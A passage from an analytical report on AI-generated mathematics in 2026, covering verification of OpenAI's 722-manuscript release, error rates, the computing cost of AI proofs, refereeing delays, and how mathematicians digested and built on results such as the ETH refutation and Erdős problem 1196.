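It is also a little high, because about 38 of the formal proofs establish something other than the headline result. Without those, about 250 manuscripts, or 35 percent, have a Lean proof of what they announce. The share is higher for the most prominent problems. Xie's first pass labelled the headline result as formalised in 19 of 38 families, although two of the 19 had been only partly inspected. One of those two, the Mahler family, has Lean code that covers only symmetric shapes.

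That leaves about 470 manuscripts whose main result depended entirely on the written argument. OpenAI warned in the repository's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and promised to fix problems quickly and add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. Liu describes about half of the 722 as unverified at release.

### One wrong sign, three papers

The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). All three failed because of one sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. One of the three dealt with a case of the Hodge conjecture in eight dimensions.

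Publishing so many papers together carries a particular risk when they build on one another. Normally, a mathematician who builds on a new preprint waits until others have looked at it, or at least knows that it is new and might be wrong. Here, the same model wrote both the underlying papers and the ones that rely on them, and OpenAI released them all on the same day. Four other papers in the release cite the theorem about the zeta function, which has a Lean proof, but other results that papers in the release build on have less support.

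The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem is a good example. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. To extend this to fractions, the manuscript supposes that an algorithm for fractions exists and uses it to build one for whole numbers. The new algorithm alternates between two searches:

1. It tries one whole-number candidate after another. If the equation has a solution, this search eventually finds it.
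2. It puts finite batches of questions about fractions to the supposed algorithm. The questions are designed so that, if the equation has no whole-number solution, some batch eventually fails.

One of the searches must end, so the new algorithm would always give an answer for whole numbers. Since that is impossible, the algorithm for fractions cannot exist either.

The difficult part is showing that the second search works, which requires the theory of elliptic curves. The proof is only 62 pages long, but it depends on two other new papers in the release, one about elliptic curves and one about a conjecture of Fontaine and Mazur. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had confirmed either paper. A referee would have to check all three papers to be sure of the proof.

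### Why 17 out of 722 is a floor

By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other manuscripts. With the three withdrawals, 17 papers, or 2.4 percent of the release, had known errors after four days. Leech and colleagues rightly call such repairs normal for mathematics at the frontier; Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed a far more serious one.

At least 17 of the 722 papers had problems, but the error rate is unknown because nobody has published how many papers readers had checked. The 17 errors should be divided by that number, not by all 722, because most of the papers had not been read carefully after four days. If readers had checked 100 papers by then, the error rate would be 17 percent, and if they had checked 50, it would be 34 percent.

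The 17 also combine two kinds of error. Some were repaired and the theorem still stands, but three led to withdrawals, which leave those papers without a proof. The withdrawals are 0.4 percent of the release. A fairer rate excludes the papers whose main theorem was checked in Lean, since Lean would have rejected a proof with a fatal sign error. Three of the roughly 470 remaining papers is 0.6 percent, which is also a minimum.

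Liu's November notes give the same totals of three papers withdrawn and fourteen revised in the first days. They also contain the best evidence that more errors remained. Liu and colleagues ran OSVerify, their AI proof checker, on 11 of OpenAI's preprints and found mistakes in every one. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision.

OSVerify uses one AI agent to propose errors and another to test whether each proposed error is real, so the first agent can propose even doubtful errors without giving the user many false alarms. Papers that pass an ordinary AI review may still contain errors. In another case Liu describes, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex found nothing wrong with a number theory paper in 12 rounds of review, and OSVerify then found an error. OpenAI's internal model had also missed the mistakes in the 11 preprints.

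All 11 papers contained mistakes. If they were a random sample, the share of flawed papers in the whole release would probably be above 76 percent, because at that share all 11 would be flawed only about one time in twenty. But people demonstrating a tool tend to choose papers they can judge, and Liu helped to build the system. The result is still good evidence that mistakes are common in these manuscripts and that 2.4 percent is far too low. It is not evidence that many of the theorems are false, because all 11 main conclusions held up.

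### Who checked what

The Lean proofs were the easiest part for outsiders to check, because one person could check them all without specialist knowledge of the 372 problems. McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs OpenAI had supplied and confirmed that they were internally consistent, without claiming to understand any of them. Someone else separately repeated the check for the theorem about the zeta function. The theorem's formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so it is unlikely to differ from the intended theorem.

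On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that most of the other formal statements had not yet been confirmed to match the written theorems. Buzzard's count a month later was a partial check, and it found mismatches that rerunning the code could not have revealed.

Xie's survey comes closest to a systematic audit of novelty and citations. It covers 38 of the 372 families (about 10 percent). An AI read each family separately and usually picked out up to three ideas that looked new. It followed each idea through the proof, searched the literature for earlier versions, and graded the idea as new, a new combination of known methods, incremental or unclear. In a second stage, the survey compared the theorem statements and some of the supporting arguments with OpenAI's files and corrected its descriptions.

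The grades for novelty are mixed. The key device in the Unique Games proof counts as new, and so does the pair of searches for Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties counts as a combination of known methods. The most common pattern is to apply an established theorem in a field where nobody seems to have used it. For example, one proof applies a 1983 theorem about maps without fixed points to a question about infinite groups.

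Xie also lists "rediscovery without citation" among the recurring patterns. The referees in First Proof's June test had complained about the same thing, so the weakness was not limited to short answers written under a time limit.

Xie's survey is a useful guide to the papers, but it cannot settle whether they are right or original. Xie states that the survey did not include verifying proofs or compiling Lean code. For some families, the AI relied partly on its training instead of a new search, so it could easily have missed obscure earlier work. The 38 families were also chosen because their problems are famous. Experts know the literature on such problems well, so an earlier proof is less likely to have been overlooked than one for a minor question that few people have thought about.

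The survey did produce a piece of new mathematics. One family concerns circuits built from layers of AND and OR gates, and gives a task that circuits with three layers can perform only if they have an enormous number of gates. Xie took a lemma from that paper and extended the result to any fixed number of layers D, from three upwards. For inputs of n bits, the number of gates must be at least

2^(c · (n log n / log log n)^(1/(D − 1)))

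for large n, where c is a positive constant that depends on D. With three layers, the exponent grows slightly faster than √n, the barrier that the original paper set out to break. Xie has left the full proof for a separate paper. Reusing a lemma is not the same as refereeing it, but it is one of the ways in which mathematicians find errors, because someone who builds on a statement has a strong reason to make sure that it is true.

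### What outsiders could not test

Anyone could inspect the papers, but not the process that produced them. OpenAI had not released the model, although it said it was working to release it. Other mathematicians therefore could not give the model the same problem again to see whether it would find the same proof, a different one or none. This matters because luck can play a large part in the result, as it did in Adamczewski and Bloom's repeated runs on Erdős problems.

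Most of the prompts were missing too. OpenAI published them, with summaries of the model's reasoning, for only ten results. It calls the summaries "reasoning traces", a name that Leech and colleagues reject because the documents are heavily compressed. For the other 362 families, readers cannot check the company's claim that a typical prompt simply posed the problem. A prompt could also suggest a method or supply a key lemma, as happened in one of Axiom's number theory papers, and the finished manuscript might not show it.

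A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study had asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. OpenAI had consulted the group and followed some of its advice. It gave estimates of the computing used and the number of problems attempted, which most earlier announcements had left out. It also keeps every earlier version of a paper public, so outsiders could follow the first corrections. But the 9.3 percent rate still depends on OpenAI's own account of what it attempted, and nobody without access to the model can measure it again.

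### How many people have read the papers

According to Xie, nobody had peer-reviewed any of the manuscripts as of 11 October, and OpenAI's catalogue of formal proofs listed their review status as "unchecked". In November, Liu still wrote that many of the results would be publishable in top journals "if correct". There is no public count of how many of the papers a person has read in full. There is also no public sign that OpenAI has submitted any of them to a journal, where a paper without human authors would have nobody to answer the referees.

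First Proof's June test needed 30 experts for two days to grade 39 solutions. At that pace, checking the 722 manuscripts would take about 555 experts the same two days. The real effort would be much greater, because First Proof chose problems with human proofs of at most eight pages, and some of OpenAI's manuscripts are 170 to 200 pages long. Even if everyone trusted the Lean proofs completely, about 470 papers would still need checking.

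Some of those papers will get much more attention than others. The theorem about the zeta function attracted experts within days, but a paper on a minor question may go years without a careful reading. OpenAI has offered to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes, but these are meant for the major results.

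## How much time and money does AI save?

An average result in OpenAI's October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, but reading all the papers properly would take hundreds of experts. How much AI saves therefore depends on which part of the work one measures. Someone has to find a proof, write it up and check it before referees assess the paper and other mathematicians come to understand the proof. Most of the published prices cover only finding the proof.

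### The price of a solution

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed "to find solutions" to its ten August problems at roughly $2,000, or $200 a problem. This figure uses the prices of Sol, a cheaper model than the early version of Astra that found the proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom say Astra later cost about twice as much as Sol, so the total at Astra's prices would be closer to $4,000.

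The $2,000 doesn't cover preparing the manuscripts, which OpenAI's staff did with the model's help, or formalising each argument in Lean, which the model did afterwards. OpenAI gives no price for either step. It also doesn't disclose how many other problems it ran the model on, so the $2,000 may leave out the cost of every problem the model failed to solve.

Leech and colleagues estimate that, for the October release, three hours of ChatGPT Pro cost "very very roughly" $100 to $1,000 per result. This average excludes failures.

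Neither figure includes the cost of training the model, staff salaries or the time of outside readers. Training costs matter in judging whether AI is a cheap way to do mathematics overall, but they matter little to a mathematician deciding whether to try an existing model on one more problem, because the company has already paid for the training.

The readers' time matters in both cases, and it can easily cost more than the tokens. In First Proof's June test, 30 experts spent two days grading 39 solutions, or about a day and a half of expert time per solution. ChatGPT produced its ten solutions for $117 in total.

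Most of what experts read may also be wrong. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on an AI formalisation system, cites Google DeepMind's finding that only 13 of 200 graded solutions to Erdős problems (6.5 percent) were "meaningfully correct". The graders therefore assessed about 15 solutions for each one that met that standard. Only five of the 13 seemed to be new, or one for every 40 assessed.

### What failures do to the price

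If every attempt costs the same amount c and a share p of attempts succeed, each success costs an average of c/p. At the October success rate of 9.3 percent, that is about 10.8 times the cost of one attempt, so a range of $100 to $1,000 per attempt becomes about $1,100 to $10,800 per success. Counting only full solutions raises the multiplier to about 17.

Failed attempts usually cost more than successful ones, though, because a model that hasn't found a proof will often continue until its budget runs out. If they cost twice as much, the multiplier at a 9.3 percent success rate rises from 10.8 to 20.5.

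The best data come from Adamczewski and Bloom's test of GPT-6 Astra on 68 important Erdős conjectures. The two solutions that counted cost $218 and $247. But the whole test, with a budget of $300 for each conjecture, cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution.

The run cost more than the software recorded, because Adamczewski and Bloom ran the test before OpenAI had published Astra's prices and the software used Sol's rates instead. At Astra's prices, each failed attempt had cost $545 to $572 by the time it hit the limit, and the whole run cost about $37,000. It solved three conjectures, though one didn't count because its solution cost $405. The average across all three was about $12,000 per solution.

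They also made many further attempts, which brought the total to five solved conjectures for more than $220,000. The 14 successful attempts cost only about $4,600, or 2 percent of the total. Counting only the cheapest successful attempt on each conjecture gives less than $1,600. A company with these results could truthfully announce that its model had solved five important problems with $1,600 of tokens. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its figure of $2,000 for ten problems was calculated in a similar way.

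Tsoukalas and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus resolved nine of 353 Erdős problems at a cost of "a few hundred dollars" per problem. If each attempt cost $300, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per problem resolved.

| Test or release | Successes | Cost per attempt or solution | Cost per success with failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | 10 of an unknown number | $200 per solution | Unknown |
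| OpenAI, October | 372 of about 4,000 | $100 to $1,000 per result | $1,100 to $10,800, if failures cost the same |
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9 of 353 | A few hundred dollars | About $12,000, at $300 per attempt |
| FrontierMath Erdős, official run | 2 of 68 | Up to $300 per attempt | About $10,000 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, all attempts | 5 of 68 | $47 to $1,384 per successful attempt | More than $44,000 |

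Easier problems cost far less. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service that completes Lean proofs with an open-weight model. The service solves problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition, for an average of $0.17 per problem in token charges, including all failed attempts. A price for an AI proof is therefore of little use without a description of the problem.

Prices are also falling quickly. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple program for formal proof search in Lean. One test used 100 research conjectures that people had already solved, 66 of which a Google DeepMind system had proved with a limit of $100 per problem. The simple program matched that score with a limit of $25 using Gemini 3.1 Pro, and with less than $9 using the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

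It was much less successful on open problems, settling eight of 236. The longest successful attempt across all the tests by Moalla and colleagues took 95 hours, so even a proof that needs no human help can take days.

The cost of a human solution is harder to estimate. If a mathematician costs an employer $2,000 a week, $10,000 pays for five weeks of work, which seems a low price for solving an important open problem. But a fair comparison would also count the months mathematicians spend on problems they never solve, and nobody adds those up.

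### Erdős problem 1196

The most closely documented case of AI saving time involves a problem about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Erdős gave each such set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) for every member a. The set of all primes has the highest possible score, about 1.64. In 1966 Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if all the members are large, the score can't be much more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford had lowered the proven limit to about 1.4 but got stuck there.

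On 13 April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt. The model found a proof in about 80 minutes and wrote it up as a paper in another 30, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*. Price sent the proof to Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, who alerted experts. Within two days, mathematicians had checked it in Lean and Tao had found a simpler proof, according to the blog post *21st Century Mathematics* (2026).

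The experts did substantial work in those two days. Lichtman said the model's raw output was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out what it meant (Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*). The central idea was simple enough to describe with a picture.

The proof can be pictured as water flowing from every number to its smaller divisors, with 1/(n log n) units passing through each number n. Of the water leaving 12, for example, 28 percent goes to 6, 28 percent to 3 and 44 percent to 4. Water leaving a number can reach only that number's divisors. Since no member of a primitive set divides another, no water passes through two members, and the set's score can't exceed the total flow. For numbers above x, that total is at most 1 plus an error that shrinks like 1/log x, which proves the conjecture.

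The full paper, *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), followed in May. Its eight authors, who include Price, Lichtman and Tao, use the same method to prove several other results, including a second conjecture from 1966, and give a shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman first proved in 2022. GPT models produced or helped with several of the first proofs, but the authors wrote and reviewed the final versions. In this case, finding and drafting the proof took under two hours, checking and first simplifying it took two days, and writing a proper account took weeks.

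Solving the problem in 80 minutes was also lucky. People tried it ten more times with the same model and others. Eight of those trials produced no proof, and the other two succeeded only after mathematicians gave hints. Price says a different Erdős problem took more than 20 follow-up prompts and perhaps 15 to 20 hours of the model's time.

The problem had been open for 60 years, but Tao thinks it was probably easier than expected and that everyone who tried it had made "a slight wrong turn at move one". The model saved the time specialists would have needed to notice that mistake, rather than 60 years of work, and nobody can estimate how long that would have taken.

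### Thirteen days with the quasi-Riemann proof

The 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a result often called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, was much harder for readers. OpenAI released it on 6 October, and by 19 October number theorists understood it well enough to explain how it works, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

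The proof's readers had several advantages. It introduced no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University had pioneered some of its techniques, so there were already experts who could read it and had good reason to put other work aside. Thirteen days is therefore close to the best case for a proof of this length. Even then, according to Quanta Magazine, the experts were only starting to learn what the result could mean.

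Other mathematicians built on the proof before the end of the month. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) moved the boundary below the original 7/8 (0.875). OpenAI's Codex helped draft the paper and search for better bounds, and the new boundaries have Lean proofs. A second paper, *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026), also lowered the original boundary, but only to a value above 0.87. In November, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the full Riemann hypothesis made all these boundaries obsolete for the zeta function.

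Most AI proofs have had less attention. Bloom wrote informal explanations for the five Erdős conjectures that GPT-6 Astra solved, and calls them placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. Bloom has already found a more natural way to understand one of the proofs, using lattices instead of the model's matrices. Each successful attempt took between 5 and 84 hours of computing time, but nobody knows how long it will take to understand the results fully.

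### From 11 days to 30 hours

Checking has become much faster for proofs that an AI can formalise. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took a swarm of AI agents 11 days in September. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that on 9 November the company announced it could do the same work in 30 hours, nearly nine times as fast.

These times are for theorems that people had already proved, with a large literature for the agents to follow. They also don't measure cost, since a swarm can use a lot of computing in 30 hours.

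AI can save the most on long proofs that human readers have struggled to check. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the corrected argument grew to more than 500 pages. A formal verification confirmed the result in November 2026.

Formalisation can also catch mistakes that referees missed. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. All were minor and correctable.

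### How long refereeing takes

The *Journal of the London Mathematical Society* took 265 days to accept a paper in 2025, down from 321 in 2023, according to the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS*. The median time to a first decision was only 38 days, partly because first decisions include quick rejections.

Smaller journals can be faster. The median paper that *Communications in Mathematics* accepted in 2025 took 102 days from submission to acceptance, and the median published paper took 117 days to appear (Communications in Mathematics' *Statistics*). The journal accepted only 23 papers that year, so its figures are less reliable than a large journal's.

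Some mathematics journals take more than a year to publish a paper after accepting it, usually because they accept more pages than they can print. The London Mathematical Society has removed its limits on pages and articles. It also put seven section editors in charge of accepting papers for its two journals, and it credits this change with much of the improvement in reviewing times. Journals can therefore save weeks without AI.

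### The bottleneck sum

Suppose a mathematician needs 8 months to find a proof and 1 month to write it up, and refereeing then takes 15 months, for a total of 24. If AI cuts the finding and writing to almost nothing, 15 months remain, so the whole process is only 1.6 times as fast. If machine checking also removes 10 months of refereeing, 5 months remain and the process is 4.8 times as fast.

The assumed 15 months is longer than the measured delays above, so the table uses each journal's time from submission to acceptance instead. It keeps the assumed 9 months for finding and writing. The last column is again based on the assumption that machine checking removes two-thirds of the refereeing time.

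| Refereeing time | Total without AI | With almost no time for finding and writing | With two-thirds of refereeing also gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months (assumed) | 24 months | 15 months, 1.6 times as fast | 5 months, 4.8 times as fast |
| 265 days (*Journal of the London Mathematical Society*) | 17.7 months | 8.7 months, 2.0 times as fast | 2.9 months, 6.1 times as fast |
| 102 days (*Communications in Mathematics*) | 12.4 months | 3.4 months, 3.7 times as fast | 1.1 months, 11 times as fast |

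The last column is optimistic. Nobody has measured how much refereeing time goes into checking correctness, and a paper can spend much of the wait in a queue. Referees would still have to judge whether the result is new and important, and whether the Lean statement matches the written theorem. If AI leads people to submit many more papers, the queues could get longer.

The sum also measures the time until a journal accepts the paper, but other mathematicians start using a result before then. Tao simplified the proof of problem 1196 within two days, and follow-ups to the quasi-Riemann proof appeared within weeks, all without waiting for a referee. Checking and digesting results therefore slow the progress of mathematics more than refereeing does, though the journal's delay still matters a great deal to a young mathematician who needs published papers to get a job.

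### No controlled studies

There appear to be no controlled studies of whether AI makes research mathematicians more productive, and no surveys of how much time it saves them. Tao, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, has observed that most evidence about AI in research mathematics has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". In their survey of AI and formal mathematics, Jiang and colleagues want researchers to report the computing and human help behind each result, and they give no estimate of success across the field.

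Ryu's work on Nesterov's method is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. According to Tokenfeed's *Math is the road to AGI*, a second-hand account of an OpenAI podcast, Ryu had spent 40 hours on the problem without AI and made no progress. Ryu then proved a simplified version in about 12 hours with ChatGPT. But Ryu may have learned from the earlier 40 hours which approaches to avoid and how to spot the model's mistakes. The example may also be unrepresentative, because OpenAI had good reason to invite a mathematician whose attempt had worked.

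A fair test would assign similar problems at random to mathematicians working with and without AI. It would have to count the hours they spent on failed attempts and on checking wrong proofs, as well as the time other people needed to understand the results.

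## What is a proof worth before people understand it?

In 2026, AI systems often produced a correct proof before anyone understood it. This had happened earlier with the four colour theorem, but it had been rare. The Substack post *Even more on AI and math* observes that before computers, the best way to make sure a statement was correct was to understand why.

A proof can settle a question, support theorems that depend on the answer, supply methods for other problems, lead to practical uses and help people understand the subject. Some of these benefits are available as soon as the proof exists, but others require somebody to understand it first.

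### Settling a question

Sometimes people only need to know whether a statement is true. In 2009 Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis considered polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. They conjectured that if the value varies by a fixed amount, at least one input must have a substantial influence on it. They also proved that, if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer could not answer yes-or-no questions about a long string of random bits with dramatically fewer looks at the string than an ordinary computer needs.

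Aaronson (2026) reported in November, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, that an AI had proved the conjecture. The limit on quantum computers followed immediately, because the 2009 argument needs only the conjecture to be true. Most experts had not believed in such speedups, so the proof made certain what they already strongly believed.

An answer can also correct the literature. Quanta Magazine describes an object, discovered by AI, that an influential 1996 paper had said could not exist. Mathematicians now think the 1996 paper is wrong. A formal proof has made them confident in the new result, but Mohammed Abouzaid, one of First Proof's organisers, says mathematicians have only begun to digest the argument.

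### What grew out of the unit-distance disproof

Before anyone can reuse a method, someone has to find it in the proof. The unit-distance disproof is the best case to follow because readers could start from a companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), instead of the AI's own proof. In July, Tao published another account, *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), on his blog, What's new.

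By August, OpenAI could list five papers that built on the result. Cosmin Pohoata applied related ideas to polynomials in *Split primes and the Elekes-Rónyai problem* (2026), and wrote *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) with two coauthors. The other three were about communication between computers, finding the two points furthest apart in a set, and the sum-product conjecture.

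The sum-product conjecture is about how many different sums and products a set of numbers can produce. Adding any two of the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or one to itself, gives 9 different sums, while multiplying them the same way gives 14 products. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 give 15 sums but only 9 products. Erdős conjectured that no large set can keep both counts low. For a set of n numbers, the larger count should be about n raised to a power that approaches 2 as n grows.

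Bloom, Sawin and colleagues (2026), in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers*, constructed sets for which both counts stay below n^(2−c), for some fixed c above zero. They started from an older construction that multiplies a few powers, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, by a run of consecutive numbers. The powers keep down the number of products, and the run keeps the sums within a short range. But powers grow so fast that only a few fit, so the older construction's saving is too small to disprove the conjecture.

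The new construction replaces the powers with units. A unit is a number in a given number system whose reciprocal is also in that system. Among the numbers a + b√2, with a and b integers, 1 + √2 is a unit because its reciprocal is √2 − 1. The product of two units is another unit, so units behave much like powers. Suitable systems of higher degree d (the system in this example has degree 2) have far more units of moderate size.

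Bloom and colleagues multiply each unit in such a collection by each member of a box of other numbers from the system. The number of products is then at least 2^d times smaller than n², while the number of sums stays only slightly above n. Since n also grows exponentially with d, the saving of 2^d is a fixed power of n. If n were 1,024^d, for example, the saving would be n^(1/10), because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. The actual saving is tiny, with c around 0.00000087, but any fixed c above zero disproves the conjecture. The conjecture may still be true for whole numbers, because the construction needs systems of ever higher degree.

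The unit-distance disproof also uses number systems of ever higher degree, and it inspired Bloom and colleagues to look at the sum-product problem again. They discussed early ideas with GPT-5.5 Pro, which suggested one short lemma, but people produced almost everything else. Two of the four authors, Bloom and Sawin, had helped to digest the AI's disproof. They could not have got the construction from knowing only that the unit-distance conjecture was false.

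AI systems can reuse methods too. *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026) reports that an AI agent also disproved the conjecture on its own. The author then used GPT models to help understand the agent's proofs before verifying them.

*The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) is about placing n points, each on its own line, so that every point is as far as possible from the other lines. Its author planned to use number systems of high degree to reach a distance of about 1/n^(4/5). GPT-5.6 Pro supplied the decisive idea for reaching about 1/n^(2/3), where the exponent is the best possible. For a million points, ignoring constants, this distance is about six times as large as the one originally planned.

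By October, mathematicians were studying the limits of the new constructions. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) finds that such constructions can't disprove the conjecture within one fixed number system.

### What fell with the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A result can also remove support from other theorems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999, is about 3-SAT, a puzzle with n true-or-false variables and a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets every condition. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

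On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that needs about 2 to the power of n log log n/√(log n) steps, up to a constant in the exponent. With logarithms to base 2 and the constant ignored, the exponent falls from n to 0.97n for a million variables, and to 0.46n for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. The saving grows much too slowly to make large puzzles practical to solve, but it grows without limit, which contradicts ETH. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

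Computer scientists had translated 3-SAT into hundreds of other problems and used ETH to argue that those problems are hard. For example, one can turn a 3-SAT puzzle with s variables and conditions into a flat network with about s² points. The network has a round trip through every point exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that finds such trips in 2^(n^0.4) steps on a network of n points would solve the puzzle in about 2^(s^0.8) steps. ETH implied that no such algorithm exists.

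The translation is still valid, but the argument needs a new assumption. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH) of 1990. SH allows some savings on 3-SAT but rules out an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps, or one with any other fixed power of n below 1 in place of n^0.99. The new algorithms are consistent with SH, and many old results still hold in a slightly weaker form. The table gives the exponent of 2 in each running time; the decimals stand for any fixed number below 1, 1/2 or 1/3.

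| Problem | ETH ruled out growth slower than | SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the fewest points that touch every link of a network with n points | n | n^0.99 |
| Finding a round trip through a flat network with n points | √n | n^0.49 |
| Placing guards to watch a terrain with n points | ∛n | n^0.33 |
| Colouring a network with the fewest colours, where k (its treewidth) measures how far it is from a tree | k log k | k^0.99 |

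The last row shows the drawback of the switch. SH can't be used to detect logarithmic factors, so it can't establish that the factor log k is necessary. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, uses a different assumption to recover some of the old results and prove seven bounds.

Only some problems gained faster algorithms. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow explains that the new algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same obstacle appears when a solution has to form one connected piece. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) notes that a natural way to express this condition uses about n log n variables, which cancels the saving.

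*Furthest Pair Requires Quadratic Time in Superconstant Dimension under SETH* (Saha, Xu and Ye, 2026) is one of the five papers that built on the unit-distance result. It uses techniques from the disproof to show that, if SETH is true, finding the two points furthest apart among n points takes nearly n² steps when the number of dimensions grows with n, however slowly. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro first found the proof. SETH is a stronger version of ETH, and both were disproved in October. The theorem is still correct as a conditional statement, but it no longer gives a reason to think that a faster algorithm is impossible.

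Other assumptions failed besides ETH. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch describes Anthropic's faster algorithms for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero and the shortest routes between every pair of points in a network. Each problem has about 15 to 20 equivalent problems, which all became slightly faster to solve at the same time. Nobody had to understand the new algorithms for this to happen, because people had already proved the equivalences.

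*The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), which refutes yet another assumption, argues that such hypotheses are guides to the problems researchers should attack first, rather than dogmas, and that they served this purpose. But SH and Molter's assumption are also unproved. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) concludes that hardness results that depend on no hypothesis have become more important, although current methods are far from proving them for general computers.

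People understood the ETH refutation unusually quickly. Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted proofs that were simpler because they didn't aim for the best bounds. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed a month later with a self-contained 18-page proof. They used ChatGPT extensively, but say that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own. By comparison, the repository hosting Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the paper "Human understanding: some parts".

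### Practical use

Three days after OpenAI's October release, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knew of no direct practical use for any of its results. One of them is a faster algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. It breaks a barrier from the 1960s by replacing a factor of log n with roughly (log n)^0.9999999999999. For a signal with a billion values, that would save less than one step in a trillion, even ignoring the extra work such algorithms usually involve.

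Aaronson nevertheless has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 families would find new uses for them, including practical ones. Tao similarly argues that many applications become feasible only after mathematicians fully understand the underlying theory.

This is plausible, but a lack of understanding isn't always the obstacle. A computer can run an algorithm whether or not its user knows why it works, and the new Fourier transform is impractical because the saving is so small. Understanding it could lead to a better algorithm based on the same idea. Aaronson also allows that people may leave the understanding and applying to AI. The minimal distance paper suggests that AI can do some of this within mathematics, but it is not evidence about products or engineering.

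To put a price on AI's contribution, researchers would need to follow a fixed set of AI-generated results, along with similar problems that AI tried and failed to solve, and record which papers, patents and products used each answer. They would also need to record whether the user needed only the statement or also the method, how much work went into digesting it, and how soon people would probably have solved the problem without AI. The last of these is the hardest to estimate. An estimate of what mathematics as a whole adds to an economy would not isolate AI's contribution, because it would mostly reflect theorems that people proved long ago.

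Even good data of this kind would miss much of what mathematicians care about. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, points out that most theorems have no direct practical application and matter because people value them. He also argues that society needs mathematically trained people to keep control of systems that do most of its thinking. The academic research community that does much of this training has only about 8,000 people in the United States.

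### The Riemann proof as something to read

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case of an answer that is certain but unexplained. The AI-written prose version runs past 250,000 pages, which would take almost seven years to read at 100 pages a day. Four days after the release, Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true", as quoted in McBurnett's list of the work that followed.

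Much of that work consisted of making the proof shorter:

| Version | Length |
|---|---|
| Alpöge and Claude's Lean code | 17.4 million lines |
| AI-written prose version | More than 250,000 pages |
| Lean code by Luke Sernau and colleagues, with Claude | About 300,000 lines |
| Explanation that Michael Rubinstein directed and three AI systems wrote | 265 pages |
| Account that Jimmie Adriazola directed and Claude drafted | 73 pages, with some steps taken on trust |
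| Outline of the shortened proof, also from Rubinstein | 45 pages |

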